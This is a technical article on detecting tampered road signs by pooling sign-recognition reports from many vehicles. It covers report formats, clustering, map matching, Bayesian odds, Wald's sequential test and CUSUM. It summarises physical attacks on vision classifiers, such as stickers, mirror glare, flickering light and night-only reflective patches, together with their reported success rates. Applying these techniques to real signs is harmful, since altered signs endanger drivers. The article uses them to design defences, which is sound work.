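# Detecting tampered road signs by pooling what many vehicles read

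## Altered road signs and what vehicles report about them

Traffic sign recognition is a function of modern cars that uses a camera and software to find and interpret road signs. It shows drivers the current speed limit and warns them when they exceed it. In automated vehicles, it also helps decide when to slow down or stop. The software sometimes misreads a sign, and a person can make a misreading far more likely by altering the sign.

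A single vehicle passing an altered sign has little information beyond what its own camera records. But hundreds of vehicles may pass the same sign in a day, and some already send their readings to servers that keep digital maps current. If those readings conflict with each other, or with the sign the road authority installed, the server may be able to detect the tampering. Researchers have studied parts of this idea in map-updating systems, simulations and experiments with single vehicles, but nobody appears to have published a field trial that combines these parts.

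A *sign recognition system* is the camera and software in one vehicle that find a sign and assign it a type. Its *classifier* picks the type from a fixed list. A *report* is what one vehicle sends after passing a sign once, and the *aggregator* is the server, roadside unit or vehicle that combines reports about the same sign.

### From camera frames to one sign type

A camera may record dozens of frames of a sign during the few seconds it is in view, and the vehicle's software has to combine them into one answer. Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, built a system that follows the usual steps. A detector searches every third frame for anything that looks like a sign and draws a box around it, without deciding which sign it is. A tracker links the boxes from frame to frame so that the software treats them as one object. A classifier then assigns the image inside the box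 one of 41 types, with a confidence between 0 and 1, and the system takes a vote over the last five classified images. Once a type has enough votes and a high enough average confidence, the system locks it. Another type can then replace it only with enough votes and a clearly higher confidence.

Voting matters because single frames are unreliable. On video from Indian roads, largely at night, it raised the share of signs labelled correctly from 64.75 to 75.33 percent. An older recognition model that Mishra and colleagues tested for comparison fell from 89.70 percent on selected still images to 72.90 percent on the raw video they came from. All these figures come from many frames taken by one camera at a time. Voting removes errors that appear in only a few frames, but it keeps an error that persists throughout the vehicle's approach to the sign.

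*Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline from the chipmaker Qualcomm that combines a camera with lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The lidar helps to find distant signs, which may fill only 10 by 10 pixels at 200 metres. Qualcomm reports that the pipeline missed 0.49 percent of signs over 221,068 sequences from the company's own recordings. This figure measures whether the pipeline found a sign, not whether it identified the type correctly. The pipeline also estimates how much of the sign is hidden, how readable it is and whether it applies to the road the vehicle is on. Those estimates could help an aggregator recognise dirt, fading and overgrown branches.

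### What a vehicle sends

*Assessing the Impact of Fleet Size on Crowdsourced Mapping* (Badibanga Kalenda, Bonnifait and Mittet, 2026) simulates a fleet in which a vehicle sends its tracked result when the sign leaves the camera's view, so one pass yields at most one report on a sign. A vehicle transmits only if its reading differs from its onboard map or if the server has asked for data from that area. This rule saves bandwidth but complicates tamper detection, because vehicles that read the sign as expected may send nothing, and the aggregator then has to estimate how many of them there were.

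For HERE Technologies' *HERE Road Signs* (2018), a service that supplies connected cars with current speed limits, each vehicle reported its latitude, longitude and heading, the time, the sign's type and value, and the full path it had driven. The same company's *Sensor Data Ingestion Interface Data Specification* requires only a time and a sign type for each recognised sign. The sender may add the sign's position relative to the vehicle, a confidence in whole percent, and a reference to attached media, such as an image. A vehicle can also report that it did not detect a sign, which helps to find missing signs.

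SENSORIS, a group of carmakers, suppliers and map companies, maintains a common format with finer distinctions. Slides on SENSORIS's *Sensor Interface Specification* (2019) show separate confidence values for whether a sign exists, whether it is a speed sign and whether it is a 70 sign, along with an accuracy for its position. A vehicle can therefore report high confidence that it passed a speed limit sign but low confidence in which limit it showed. The field definitions in SENSORIS's *Sensor Interface Specification* (2020) also distinguish between missing an expected sign because something blocked the camera's view and missing it when the view was clear. A miss with a blocked view is almost no evidence about the sign, while a miss with a clear view is real evidence that the sign has gone or that the detector no longer finds it.

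An image crop and the classifier's software version would help most against tampering, but an aggregator cannot count on receiving either. The crop, the small part of the frame that contains the sign, would let a person or a second classifier check the reading, but it is optional. The software version would show whether the vehicles that misread a sign share a classifier. SENSORIS's example of an observation source lists a camera's maker, model and type but no software version, although a sender could add one in a field for proprietary extensions.

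### Substitution and perturbation

*Substitution* is tampering that replaces, covers, moves or removes a sign, so that both people and cameras see something other than what the authority installed. An example is bolting a speed limit 80 plate over a speed limit 30 plate. *Perturbation* is tampering that leaves the sign readable to people but makes some classifiers misread or miss it. In the standard example, from *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign. A classifier read it as a speed limit 45 sign, though a driver would still have recognized it as a stop sign.

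After a substitution, every working sign recognition system reads the new plate correctly, so the vehicles' reports agree with each other and conflict only with the authority's decision. A perturbation affects particular classifiers, so vehicles with other software may still read the sign as before, in which case the reports differ.

Substituted plates and perturbations also differ in what drivers notice. Drivers can see a substituted plate, but those who don't know the road may have no reason to doubt it. Romano Martinez, Carter and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* that drivers can often spot stickers or odd lighting on a sign. That gives some protection where a driver can take over, although a driver who sees a sticker cannot tell what it does to a classifier. Drivers may also ignore the stickers. Eykholt and colleagues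 made theirs resemble graffiti because people are used to seeing it on signs and disregard it.

### The stop-sign experiments of 2017

Eykholt and colleagues called their method Robust Physical Perturbations. They trained two classifiers. LISA-CNN distinguished 17 common American signs and classified 91 percent of its test images correctly. GTSRB-CNN used a German collection into which the team had put American stop signs, and it classified 95.7 percent correctly.

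In the stationary tests, the researchers photographed each altered sign at 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees off centre. For the drive-by tests, they fixed a smartphone to a car, began recording about 250 feet from the sign and approached on a straight road at up to 20 miles an hour. They then ran the classifier on every tenth frame. An attack succeeded if the classifier gave the specific wrong sign type they had chosen beforehand.

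| Alteration | Classifier | Chosen wrong type | Stationary | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster over a stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Graffiti-like stickers on a stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 66.7% | – |
| Abstract stickers on a stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract stickers on a stop sign | GTSRB-CNN | Speed limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |
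| Printed poster of a right-turn sign | LISA-CNN | Stop | 73.3% | – |

Unaltered stop signs were classified correctly in every frame of the baseline drive. With the abstract stickers, a majority vote over the frames would have given the wrong sign type, and the vehicle would have sent one wrong report. Voting within a pass helps a lot against blur and glare, but it would not have helped here.

These percentages describe many frames from one camera, read by one classifier at a time, and don't directly measure how a fleet would perform. The test was also easier for the attack than a real road would be, because the team cut the sign out of each image by hand, so no detector had to find it. When the team cropped at random instead, the abstract stickers made LISA-CNN give a wrong type in 90 percent of cases and the chosen type in about 70 percent. For GTSRB-CNN, the figures were 100 percent and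 about 60 percent. The team had full access to both classifiers, made a separate sticker pattern for each, and left open how well the method would work against a classifier that the attacker cannot inspect. That last question matters most for pooling, because a fleet contains classifiers that the attacker did not design for. Tests on commercial vehicles came later.

*Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a 2023 survey by Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner, describes an early objection to these results. Lu and colleagues showed the poster signs to two standard object detectors, which still recognised them as stop signs. Lu's group later found alterations that misled a detector, but outside the laboratory these had to be large and plainly visible. The survey lists 19 attacks on sign recognition, of which it marks 15 as physical-world attacks and 11 as possible without inside knowledge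 of the classifier. The limits of the 2017 experiments therefore do not mean that sign recognition is generally protected.

*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026), a more recent review, covers a wider range of alterations. In one, a mirror reflected sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, which a classifier then read as 80. Another uses flickering light that people cannot see but that leaves stripes in a camera's image, and a third uses reflective patches that take effect only in headlights at night. Such alterations can come and go within hours, and the effect of the flickering light depends on how the camera scans its image as well as on the classifier. Two honest reports about the same sign, one from noon and one from midnight, may therefore differ for a reason that neither vehicle can detect.

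A perturbation can do harm without producing a wrong report. Romano Martinez and colleagues copied several of the older stop-sign patterns into a driving simulator. The patterns lowered the detector's score, so a simulated car travelling at 85 km/h braked late and stopped about 10 metres past the sign. If that car had sent a report after passing the sign, it would probably have correctly reported a stop sign.

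### One reading and five explanations

Classifiers sometimes misread even intact signs. A *confusion matrix* is a table that gives, for each true sign type, the probability that a classifier outputs each possible type. Each row covers one true type and sums to 1. The example below has three types.

| True type | Output: stop | Output: speed limit 30 | Output: speed limit 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.95 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
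| Speed limit 30 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| Speed limit 80 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.95 |

Badibanga Kalenda and colleagues consider the 0.95 rate on the diagonal typical of front cameras and use it in their simulation. The other numbers are illustrative. Their simulation picks the wrong type at random, whereas in the example two round plates with digits are easier to confuse with each other than with an octagon. The researchers also assume that a camera misses about 10 percent of signs. Including these misses would add a fourth column, "no reading", with 0.10 in every row, and reduce the other entries by a tenth.

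A perturbed sign needs its own row of reading probabilities. In the stationary test, GTSRB-CNN read the stop sign with abstract stickers as speed limit 80 in 12 of the 15 images, as "stop" in two and as "keep right" in one. Its probability of reading "stop" therefore fell from nearly 1 to about 0.13. The ordinary stop-sign row still applies to a classifier that the stickers do not affect.

Now suppose the authority installed a speed limit 30 sign and one vehicle reports 80. The aggregator chooses among five explanations. The numbers are again only illustrative.

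| State of the sign | Probability that a vehicle reads 80 |
|---|---|
| Intact | 0.04 |
| Worn, dirty or partly hidden | 0.10 |
| Perturbed | 0.80 with an affected classifier, 0.04 with others |
| Substituted by an 80 plate | 0.95 |
| Lawfully changed to 80 | 0.95 |

Picking the state with the highest number would be a mistake, because tampering is rare and ordinary misreadings are common. If one such sign in 10,000 carried a perturbation, and every vehicle had an affected classifier, the probability that a sign was perturbed and read as 80 would be 0.0001 × 0.80, or 0.00008. The probability that it was intact and read as 80 would be almost 0.04, about 500 times as high. The vehicle's own confidence is not enough to determine the sign's state either. GTSRB-CNN's confidence was 0.95 or higher in seven of the 12 images in which it mistook the stickered stop sign for a speed limit of 80.

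Reports from more vehicles can change these odds, because chance misreadings seldom repeat, while a perturbed or substituted sign keeps producing the same wrong type. But the last two rows of the table are identical, so readings alone cannot distinguish a plate that a vandal put up from one that the authority put up, however many vehicles report. To tell them apart, the aggregator needs a *reference record*, a stored statement of which sign should stand at that place.

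## Matching reports from many vehicles to one physical sign

An aggregator has to decide which reports concern the same sign before it can compare readings. Each report includes a position, but the positions reported for one sign vary by several metres, and two different signs can be closer together than that. Matching reports incorrectly can create a false disagreement between readings or hide a real one.

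### How a vehicle estimates where a sign stands

A camera image shows the direction of a sign but not its distance. Structure from motion can supply the distance by comparing frames taken from different points along the road and reconstructing the scene in three dimensions. The reconstruction has the right shape but no scale or compass direction, so the software takes these from the vehicle's satellite positions. *Multi-view Traffic Sign Localization with High Absolute Accuracy in Real-time* (Musa, 2022) describes such a system, built at Amazon with one camera and a high-precision satellite receiver. Its median error was 2.76 metres on city, suburban and highway roads. *Geolocating Traffic Signs using Large Imagery Datasets* (Pedersen and Torp, 2021) describes a method that needed data from only two trips and had average errors of 5.1 metres in position and 11.4 degrees in direction.

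The location accuracy an aggregator needs depends on the road. Musa estimates that an error of 50 metres may be tolerable on a highway with no similar sign nearby, but that a dense city street or a complex junction requires accuracy to within a few metres.

Averaging measurements from many vehicles locates a sign more accurately than averaging the same number from one vehicle, because it also reduces the errors that stay fixed within each vehicle. In their fleet simulation, Badibanga Kalenda and colleagues separate this fixed error, which comes from how a sensor is mounted and calibrated, from a random error that changes with each measurement. If the fixed error is typically 2 metres and the random error 3 metres, averaging 25 measurements from one vehicle leaves an error of about 2.1 metres. Averaging one measurement from each of 25 vehicles leaves about 0.7 metres, provided that their fixed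 errors are unrelated.

### Grouping positions into signs

Clustering algorithms group the scattered positions so that each group should correspond to one sign. DBSCAN, a common choice, joins points that lie within a set radius of each other and treats isolated points as noise. It does not require the number of signs in advance. Badibanga Kalenda and colleagues give 4 metres as an example radius. They compared DBSCAN with three other algorithms on simulated reports from 50 vehicles along a 1.2-kilometre urban route with 33 signs. They scored each resulting map by F1, which combines the share of mapped signs that exist with the share of existing signs that are on the map.

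DBSCAN scored 90.6 percent when the software first sorted the reports by sign type and then clustered each type separately. Without the sorting, it scored 71.2 percent because it merged different signs on the same pole. K-means, the second-best method, scored 86.2 percent with sorting, even though the researchers gave it the correct number of clusters.

Sorting reports by sign type before clustering them can hide tampering. If half the vehicles read a perturbed speed limit 30 sign as 80, the two readings end up in separate clusters. The map then shows two signs at one spot, each with unanimous support, instead of one sign with conflicting readings.

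One possible remedy is to check whether individual vehicles report both types. If a pole carries two plates and a camera misses each one 10 percent of the time, about 81 percent of passing vehicles should report both. If one plate produces two readings, each vehicle reports one or the other. The simulation did not test this remedy because it contained no tampering.

Map-makers also discard isolated reports. *An End-to-End System for Crowdsourced 3d Maps for Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2017 paper on mapping signs in San Diego, describes an algorithm that drops any sign position supported by only one journey. With more than 15 journeys, this removed about 1 percent of the data. But the first report of a newly installed plate is also isolated, so a tamper detector should keep such reports until more vehicles have passed.

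In the simulation, F1 rose from about 0.75 with five vehicles to about 0.95 with more than 25, and levelled off near 30 vehicles. Those numbers apply to building a map from scratch. Once a sign's position is on the map, the aggregator only has to match new reports to it, which should take fewer vehicles.

### Amazon's system for signs seen by its fleet

Position alone is often not enough to tell which sign a vehicle reported at a junction, where several stop signs may stand a few metres apart and face different approaches. *High Precision Map Conflation of Fleet Sourced Traffic Signs* (Kango, Eraqi and Moustafa) describes an Amazon system that uses other information as well as position. It processes detections from many vehicles in a transport fleet and prepares new signs for entry into a map.

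The software first groups the detections into clusters. It gives each detection a confidence based on the detector's own score, the estimated quality of the position, the distance to the sign and the viewing angle. Confidence is highest for a sign straight ahead and falls to zero for one at right angles to the vehicle's heading. Low-confidence detections get a larger clustering radius, so they tend to join an existing group instead of forming a false sign. Detections in one group must also agree on the vehicle's heading, the viewing angle and the direction the sign faces. The software infers the sign's direction from the flat surface of the reconstructed sign, with an average error of 18.78 degrees on 200 test signs.

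In two test regions, this method achieved an average clustering precision of 90.43 percent for traffic lights and 98.48 percent for stop signs, compared with 75.39 and 96.49 percent for clustering by a fixed distance. Mercedes-Benz also includes each sign's heading in the connected-car data it offers commercially to road authorities.

The second stage, map matching, determines which road the vehicle was on. Amazon uses a hidden Markov model, a statistical model of a sequence of unseen states that each produce a noisy measurement. Here the states are road segments and the measurements are the vehicle's positions and headings. The software looks for the sequence of segments that best explains all the measurements.

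Kango and colleagues extended an older model, which used positions only, with readings from the vehicle's compass. The probability of a measurement, if the vehicle is on a given road, is proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\sigma_m^2}-\frac{\sin^2(\delta/2)}{2\sigma_\theta^2}\right)$$

where $d$ is the distance from the measured position to the road, $\delta$ is the angle between the vehicle's heading and the road's direction of travel, and the two $\sigma$ terms are the typical sizes of the errors. A road that runs the opposite way has $\delta = 180°$, so $\sin^2(\delta/2)$ reaches its maximum of 1 and the probability falls sharply. On 886 difficult cases that the team collected by hand in one region, the compass raised accuracy from 26.41 to 84.20 percent. That is a large gain, but neither figure describes ordinary roads.

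The software then compares each sign with the existing map to decide whether it is new. Finally, a resolution model made of decision trees estimates whether a new sign can enter the map without human review. Its inputs include the number of detections, how widely they scatter, the accuracy of the satellite positions and the complexity of the junction. In audits, every checked attribute was correct for 99.28 percent of the accepted stop signs and 99.55 percent of the accepted traffic lights.

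The model achieves this precision by being selective. It accepted 51.2 percent of the valid stop signs and 20.1 percent of the valid traffic lights, and left the rest, including many at complex junctions, for human review. The audits did not cover speed limit signs, and the team did not test altered signs. A tampered sign with conflicting reports might well be sent for human review, but the published figures don't show whether it would.

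### A main road and a parallel exit

Suppose a speed limit 80 sign stands beside a main road, and a speed limit 50 sign stands 12 metres to its right, beside an exit that runs almost parallel. Sixty vehicles stay on the main road and report 80, and twenty take the exit and report 50. If the aggregator matches the reports correctly, it records two signs, each with unanimous reports. If it merges the signs, it records one sign with a quarter of the reports disagreeing, as it would if a perturbation affected a quarter of the fleet.

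This is a hard case for the Amazon model. If the exit diverges by 5 degrees, the term $\sin^2(\delta/2)$ is only about 0.002, so the compass hardly distinguishes the two roads. The vehicle's position doesn't distinguish them either when its error is several metres. The route becomes clear once the exit has curved away, so the aggregator should wait for the next few hundred metres of the vehicle's path before it assigns the report. That path can also show that the aggregator has already merged two signs. If nearly all the vehicles that reported 50 then left the main road, the reports probably come from two signs.

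A vehicle matched to the correct road can still report a sign meant for another road. *Systems, Methods, and a Computer Program Product for Updating Map Data*, a patent, describes how this happens near junctions, causing the map database to record the sign for the road the vehicle is on. In the example, some drivers who stay on the main road would report the exit's 50 sign. Their paths don't show which road the sign applies to, so the aggregator needs the sign's position and the direction it faces.

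Signs for other road users cause similar errors. Zhanabatyrova, Souza Leite and Xiao (2023), in *Automatic Map Update Using Dashcam Videos*, detected sign changes with 100 percent accuracy in a residential area but only 85 percent on a campus. Most of the campus errors came from distant signs for pedestrians and cyclists.

### How long to keep old reports

Reports about one sign also have to come from the same period, because the sign may change over time. A longer time window collects more reports but dilutes the evidence of a recent alteration with older readings. The table shows this effect for an illustrative sign that gets 40 reports a day, 24 hours after someone altered it. In the rows with a half-life, each report's weight halves every time that period passes, so old reports gradually lose influence instead of being dropped at a cutoff.

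| Reports the aggregator uses | Total weight, in fresh reports | Share from after the alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Last 30 days, equal weight | 1,200 | 3.3% |
| Last 7 days, equal weight | 280 | 14.3% |
| All, with a half-life of 7 days | about 404 | 9.4% |
| All, with a half-life of 1 day | about 58 | 50% |
| Last 24 hours, equal weight | 40 | 100% |

After one day, even an alteration that fools every vehicle changes only 3.3 percent of the readings in the 30-day window, less than the 5 percent that the simulated cameras misread anyway. A one-day window shows the change at once, but on a quiet road it may contain only two reports, which may both be ordinary errors. Busy roads can therefore use a much shorter window than quiet ones.

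Map-updating systems have reason to wait longer, because waiting keeps temporary roadworks out of the permanent map. Zhanabatyrova and colleagues would treat a change as permanent after a certain number of vehicles had seen it over a certain number of days, but they note that no standard criteria exist. A tampered sign can mislead drivers throughout this delay.

### Vehicles that pass and report nothing

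A vehicle that drives past a known sign without reporting it also provides evidence. The patent *Updating Maps and Road Status* (2020) counts both the vehicles that observed a sign and those that observed its absence. But a missing report can have several causes, and the aggregator has to rule out the harmless ones before counting it as evidence.

The server first needs a record of a vehicle's path to establish that the vehicle passed the sign. It must also establish that the vehicle would have reported the sign if it had seen it. This is not certain in a fleet like the one Badibanga Kalenda and colleagues simulate, where a vehicle may not send an expected reading. The server could remove much of this ambiguity by requesting data from every passing vehicle after the first suspicious report.

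A vehicle's lane also affects how well its camera sees a sign. The simulation counts a sign as visible if it lies within the camera's range, up to about 100 metres, and within its field of view. With a 50-degree field of view, a sign 5 metres to the side stays in view until the vehicle is about 11 metres away. From a far lane, 12 metres to the side, the sign leaves the view at about 26 metres, so the camera misses the closest and sharpest frames. Trucks in the lanes between can completely block the sign. Musa also lists sun flare, strong reflections, rain and moving wipers among the conditions in which the camera fails.

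*Perpetua* (Saavedra-Ruiz, Nashed and colleagues, 2025) describes the persistence filter, a robotics method for estimating whether an object still exists from a sequence of detections and misses. The filter uses the probability of missing an object that is there and the probability of reporting one that is not. It calculates how well each possible time of disappearance fits the sequence. Old detections are then evidence that a sign was there at the time, but they do not outweigh recent misses. *PreSIST* (2026) applies the filter to whether an object is still in its last observed position, so a moved sign also counts as gone.

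This example uses the fleet simulation's miss rate of 10 percent and assumes a 2 percent chance of reporting a sign that is not there. A silent pass, in which the vehicle reports no sign, is then 0.98 / 0.10, or 9.8, times as probable if the sign is gone as if it is still there. If vehicles had detected the sign reliably until now, and the chance of its vanishing between one pass and the next is 1 in 10,000, three silent passes in a row raise the probability that it is gone to about 10 percent, and five raise it to about 91 percent.

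If trucks block the view on half of all passes and the aggregator does not know which ones, the miss rate rises from 10 to 55 percent, and the same certainty takes about 19 consecutive passes without a detection instead of five. An aggregator that still assumed a 10 percent miss rate would wrongly flag an intact sign after five misses in a row, which would happen in about 5 percent of five-pass runs. Using a separate miss rate for each lane, or having vehicles report whether their view was clear, would preserve more of the evidence.

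The basic filter also assumes that an object that disappears never returns. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues add a second filter for reappearance, which improved accuracy over similar methods in tests on simulated and real robotics data, though not on road signs. This second filter would be useful against an attack that hides a sign from detectors only at night. Both versions assume that misses are independent, given whether the object is present. A truck parked beside a sign for an hour breaks that assumption because it can block the view from every passing vehicle. Five misses spread over a day are therefore stronger evidence than five within ten minutes.

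## Combining many readings into a verdict on one sign

Once the aggregator has matched a set of reports to one sign, it can take a vote to find which type most vehicles read. Determining whether someone has altered the sign takes a different calculation, in which the outvoted readings often provide most of the evidence.

### The majority vote

In a majority vote, every report counts once, and the type named in more than half of them wins. The French mathematician Condorcet worked out in 1785 when such a vote is more reliable than a single voter. His jury theorem assumes that voters choose between two options, one of which is correct, that each voter picks the correct one with the same probability *p*, and that their errors are independent. As the group grows, the majority's chance of being right rises towards 1 if *p* is above one half and falls towards 0 if *p* is below it.

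Two voters who join a group with an odd number of members can change its decision only if the group was split by a single vote. In that case, the other votes cancel out and one vote decides. The newcomers correct a wrong decision with probability $(1-p)p^2$, because the deciding vote has to be wrong and both of theirs right. They overturn a right decision with probability $p(1-p)^2$. The first probability is larger whenever *p* is above one half, so adding the two voters makes the majority more likely to be right.

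| Accuracy of one vehicle | 1 vehicle | 3 vehicles | 11 vehicles | 25 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 99.3% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 89.6% | 98.8% | 99.96% |
| 60% | 60% | 64.8% | 75.3% | 84.6% |
| 40% | 40% | 35.2% | 24.7% | 15.4% |

The top row is close to what ordinary front cameras achieve on intact signs, and in that case a few vehicles are enough. The bottom row could describe a perturbed sign. Once an alteration fools more than half of the vehicles, each additional report makes the wrong verdict more likely.

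Real classifiers choose among dozens of sign types, so "stop" could still be the most common reading with 40 percent of the reports if the other 60 percent were spread across many types. A perturbation tends to prevent that by concentrating the errors on one type, as the stop-sign stickers did with GTSRB-CNN.

A vote can identify a sign correctly and still miss tampering. Suppose ten vehicles report on a stop sign, and six read "stop" while four read "speed limit 45". The vote correctly gives "stop". But if vehicles read intact stop signs correctly 95 percent of the time, four or more errors should occur in only about one in 1,000 sets of ten reports. The disagreement therefore suggests tampering, but the vote discards it. Replacing the sign with a different one would not produce such disagreement at all.

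### The odds that a sign is altered

To test for tampering, the aggregator compares how well two explanations account for all the reports. Let *A* mean that the sign is altered, *I* that it is intact, and $r_1,\dots,r_n$ the types that the vehicles read. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of *A* after the reports is

$$P(A\mid r_1,\dots,r_n)=\frac{P(A)\,P(r_1,\dots,r_n\mid A)}{P(r_1,\dots,r_n)}$$

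and the same holds for *I*. Dividing one equation by the other removes the denominator, which is hard to calculate. If the vehicles' errors are independent once the state of the sign is given, the probability of the whole set of reports is the product of the probabilities of the single reports. This leaves

$$\frac{P(A\mid r_1,\dots,r_n)}{P(I\mid r_1,\dots,r_n)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(I)}\times\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(r_i\mid A)}{P(r_i\mid I)}$$

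The left side is the posterior odds, the odds of tampering after the reports. The first factor on the right is the prior odds, which reflect how common tampering is. The product is the *likelihood ratio*, with one factor for each report. The following examples use the simplest version, in which all vehicles are equally accurate, so the same reading always contributes the same factor.

Suppose vehicles read an intact stop sign as "stop" with probability 0.95 and a perturbed one with probability 0.40. A fleet would average about 0.40 on the perturbed sign if two thirds of its vehicles had a classifier that read it correctly only 13 percent of the time, as GTSRB-CNN did, and the rest still read it correctly 95 percent of the time.

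Each "stop" report then multiplies the odds of tampering by 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42, and each report of another type multiplies them by 0.60/0.05, or 12. For the ten reports above, the likelihood ratio is (0.40/0.95)⁶ × 12⁴, or about 115. If only one stop sign in 100,000 carries such a perturbation, the posterior odds are about 0.00115, so the reports raise the probability of tampering from 0.001 percent to only about 0.1 percent.

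To reach 99 percent from this prior, the likelihood ratio has to be about 9.9 million. Logarithms turn the product into a sum and make it easy to estimate how many reports this takes. The natural logarithm of 9.9 million is 16.1. A "stop" report adds −0.865 to the sum and a report of another type adds 2.485, so at a perturbed sign the average report adds

$$0.40\times(-0.865)+0.60\times 2.485\approx 1.145$$

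Dividing 16.1 by 1.145 gives about 14 reports, but the true average is nearer 15 because the last report usually takes the sum somewhat past the threshold. The number also varies by chance. Seven wrong readings in a row would be enough to reach the threshold, while about one perturbed sign in eight would need more than 20 reports.

The prior probability that a sign has been tampered with is hard to know because nobody has a good count of tampered signs, but an error in it has a limited effect on the verdict. If tampering is ten times rarer than the aggregator assumes, reaching the same certainty takes only two more reports.

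The assumed strength of the perturbation matters far more. Suppose the alteration is weaker than expected, and vehicles still read "stop" 80 percent of the time. An aggregator using factors calculated for that rate would need about 115 reports to detect the tampering. If it used the factors for a 40 percent rate, the sum would fall by about 0.2 per report on average, increasingly favoring the conclusion that the sign was intact. With those factors, the sum rises only if more than about 26 percent of the reports are wrong. One remedy is to calculate the likelihood ratio for several strengths and average the results. With two strengths, the average is at least half the larger ratio, so this method needs less than one extra report against the strong perturbation and about five against the weak one.

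The aggregator can also use which wrong type each vehicle reports. If an intact stop sign is misread as each of two wrong types 2.5 percent of the time, and the perturbation raises one of those rates to 57.5 percent, each reading of that type multiplies the odds of tampering by 23 instead of 12. The average number of reports needed falls from about 14 to about 11. The attacker's chosen type is unknown beforehand, so the aggregator has to average over the candidates here too.

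### Deciding after each report

A fixed rule, such as "collect 20 reports and then decide", wastes time on clear cases. The statistician Abraham Wald developed a test in the 1940s that checks the evidence after every observation and stops as soon as it is strong enough. His sequential probability ratio test needs two error rates that the operator accepts in advance: α, the probability of an alarm at an intact sign, and β, the probability of clearing an altered one. After each report, the aggregator updates the likelihood ratio and does one of the following:

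- If the ratio is at least (1 − β)/α, it raises an alarm.
- If the ratio is at most β/(1 − α), it treats the sign as intact.
- Otherwise, it waits for the next report.

These limits are approximate because the ratio moves in jumps and can overshoot them. With α at 1 in 10,000 and β at 1 in 100, they are 9,900 and about 0.01. Six "stop" reports in a row bring the ratio down to 0.0056 and clear the sign. Four wrong reports in a row bring it to 20,736 and raise an alarm. If the reports are wrong, "stop", wrong, wrong, "stop", wrong and wrong, the ratio moves to 12, 5, 61, 728, 306 and 3,676, and the seventh report raises the alarm by bringing it to about 44,000.

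In this example, the test needs about nine reports on average for a perturbed sign and about seven for an intact one. A test with a fixed number of reports would need 20 for the same error rates. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average, whichever of the two explanations is true. The proof assumes independent observations and correct probabilities for both explanations.

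Wald's test suits a question with a fixed answer, but a sign that was intact yesterday may be altered today. If the aggregator kept adding up its logarithms, 100 reports from an intact sign would bring the sum to about −70. After an alteration, it would take 61 reports to return to zero. The British statistician E. S. Page solved this problem in 1954 with the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart. Applied to the likelihood ratio, it resets the sum to zero whenever the sum becomes negative. Old evidence that the sign was intact then cannot outweigh new evidence that it has been altered, and the aggregator doesn't have to choose a time window. The aggregator never permanently clears a sign but keeps monitoring it.

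### How long an alarm takes

Fifteen reports may arrive within an hour or over a week. The table uses three example roads and assumes that 5 percent of passing vehicles send reports.

| Road | Vehicles a day | Reports a day | Time for 9 reports | Time for 15 reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | 10,000 | 500 | 26 minutes | 43 minutes |
| Moderate | 800 | 40 | 5.4 hours | 9 hours |
| Quiet | 40 | 2 | 4.5 days | 7.5 days |

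Traffic varies over the day, so an alteration made at midnight would take longer to detect than the table suggests. On the quiet road, someone could put up stickers on a Friday and take them down on Sunday without triggering an alarm.

The number of vehicles that pass an altered sign before the alarm does not depend on how busy the road is. If one vehicle in 20 reports, about 300 vehicles pass on either road before 15 reports arrive. Pooling does not protect these vehicles, and those whose classifiers are affected by the alteration may misread the sign. If one in five reported, the number would fall to about 75. No rule for combining reports can bring it to zero, because the evidence comes from vehicles that have already passed.

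The aggregator can act before it is certain if the first action is small. After the ten reports with a likelihood ratio of 115, a warning to drivers would almost always be a mistake. But asking the next few vehicles for an image of the sign takes little effort and could show within minutes whether the sign has been tampered with.

### False alarms across a road network

A false-alarm rate that looks small for one sign can produce many false alarms a day across a whole network. An aggregator that tests one million signs every day and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 intact signs produces about 100 false alarms a day. If one sign in 100,000 carries a perturbation, only ten signs in the network are perturbed, so at most about 9 percent of the alarms would be real. Inspectors who find nothing wrong on ten out of eleven visits may soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

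A stricter threshold reduces the false alarms quickly. The following table assumes that the test finds all ten perturbed signs.

| False-alarm rate per test | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real | Average reports at a perturbed sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 9% | 9 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 50% | 11 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 91% | 13 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 99% | 15 |

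The last row corresponds to the 99 percent threshold from the earlier example. Six more reports make false alarms a thousand times rarer. That is well worth it on a busy road, but on the quiet one it means waiting three days.

With CUSUM, the aggregator tests every sign continuously instead of once a day, so false alarms are counted somewhat differently. A threshold of 9.9 million guarantees an average of at least 9.9 million reports between false alarms at an intact sign. If a million signs each receive 40 reports a day, the network will have up to four false alarms a day on average.

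These rates depend heavily on the assumed accuracy at intact signs. Vehicles might read signs in deep shade correctly 90 percent of the time instead of 95. If the aggregator still uses the factors for 95 percent and a threshold of 9,900, false alarms at those signs become roughly 30 times as common.

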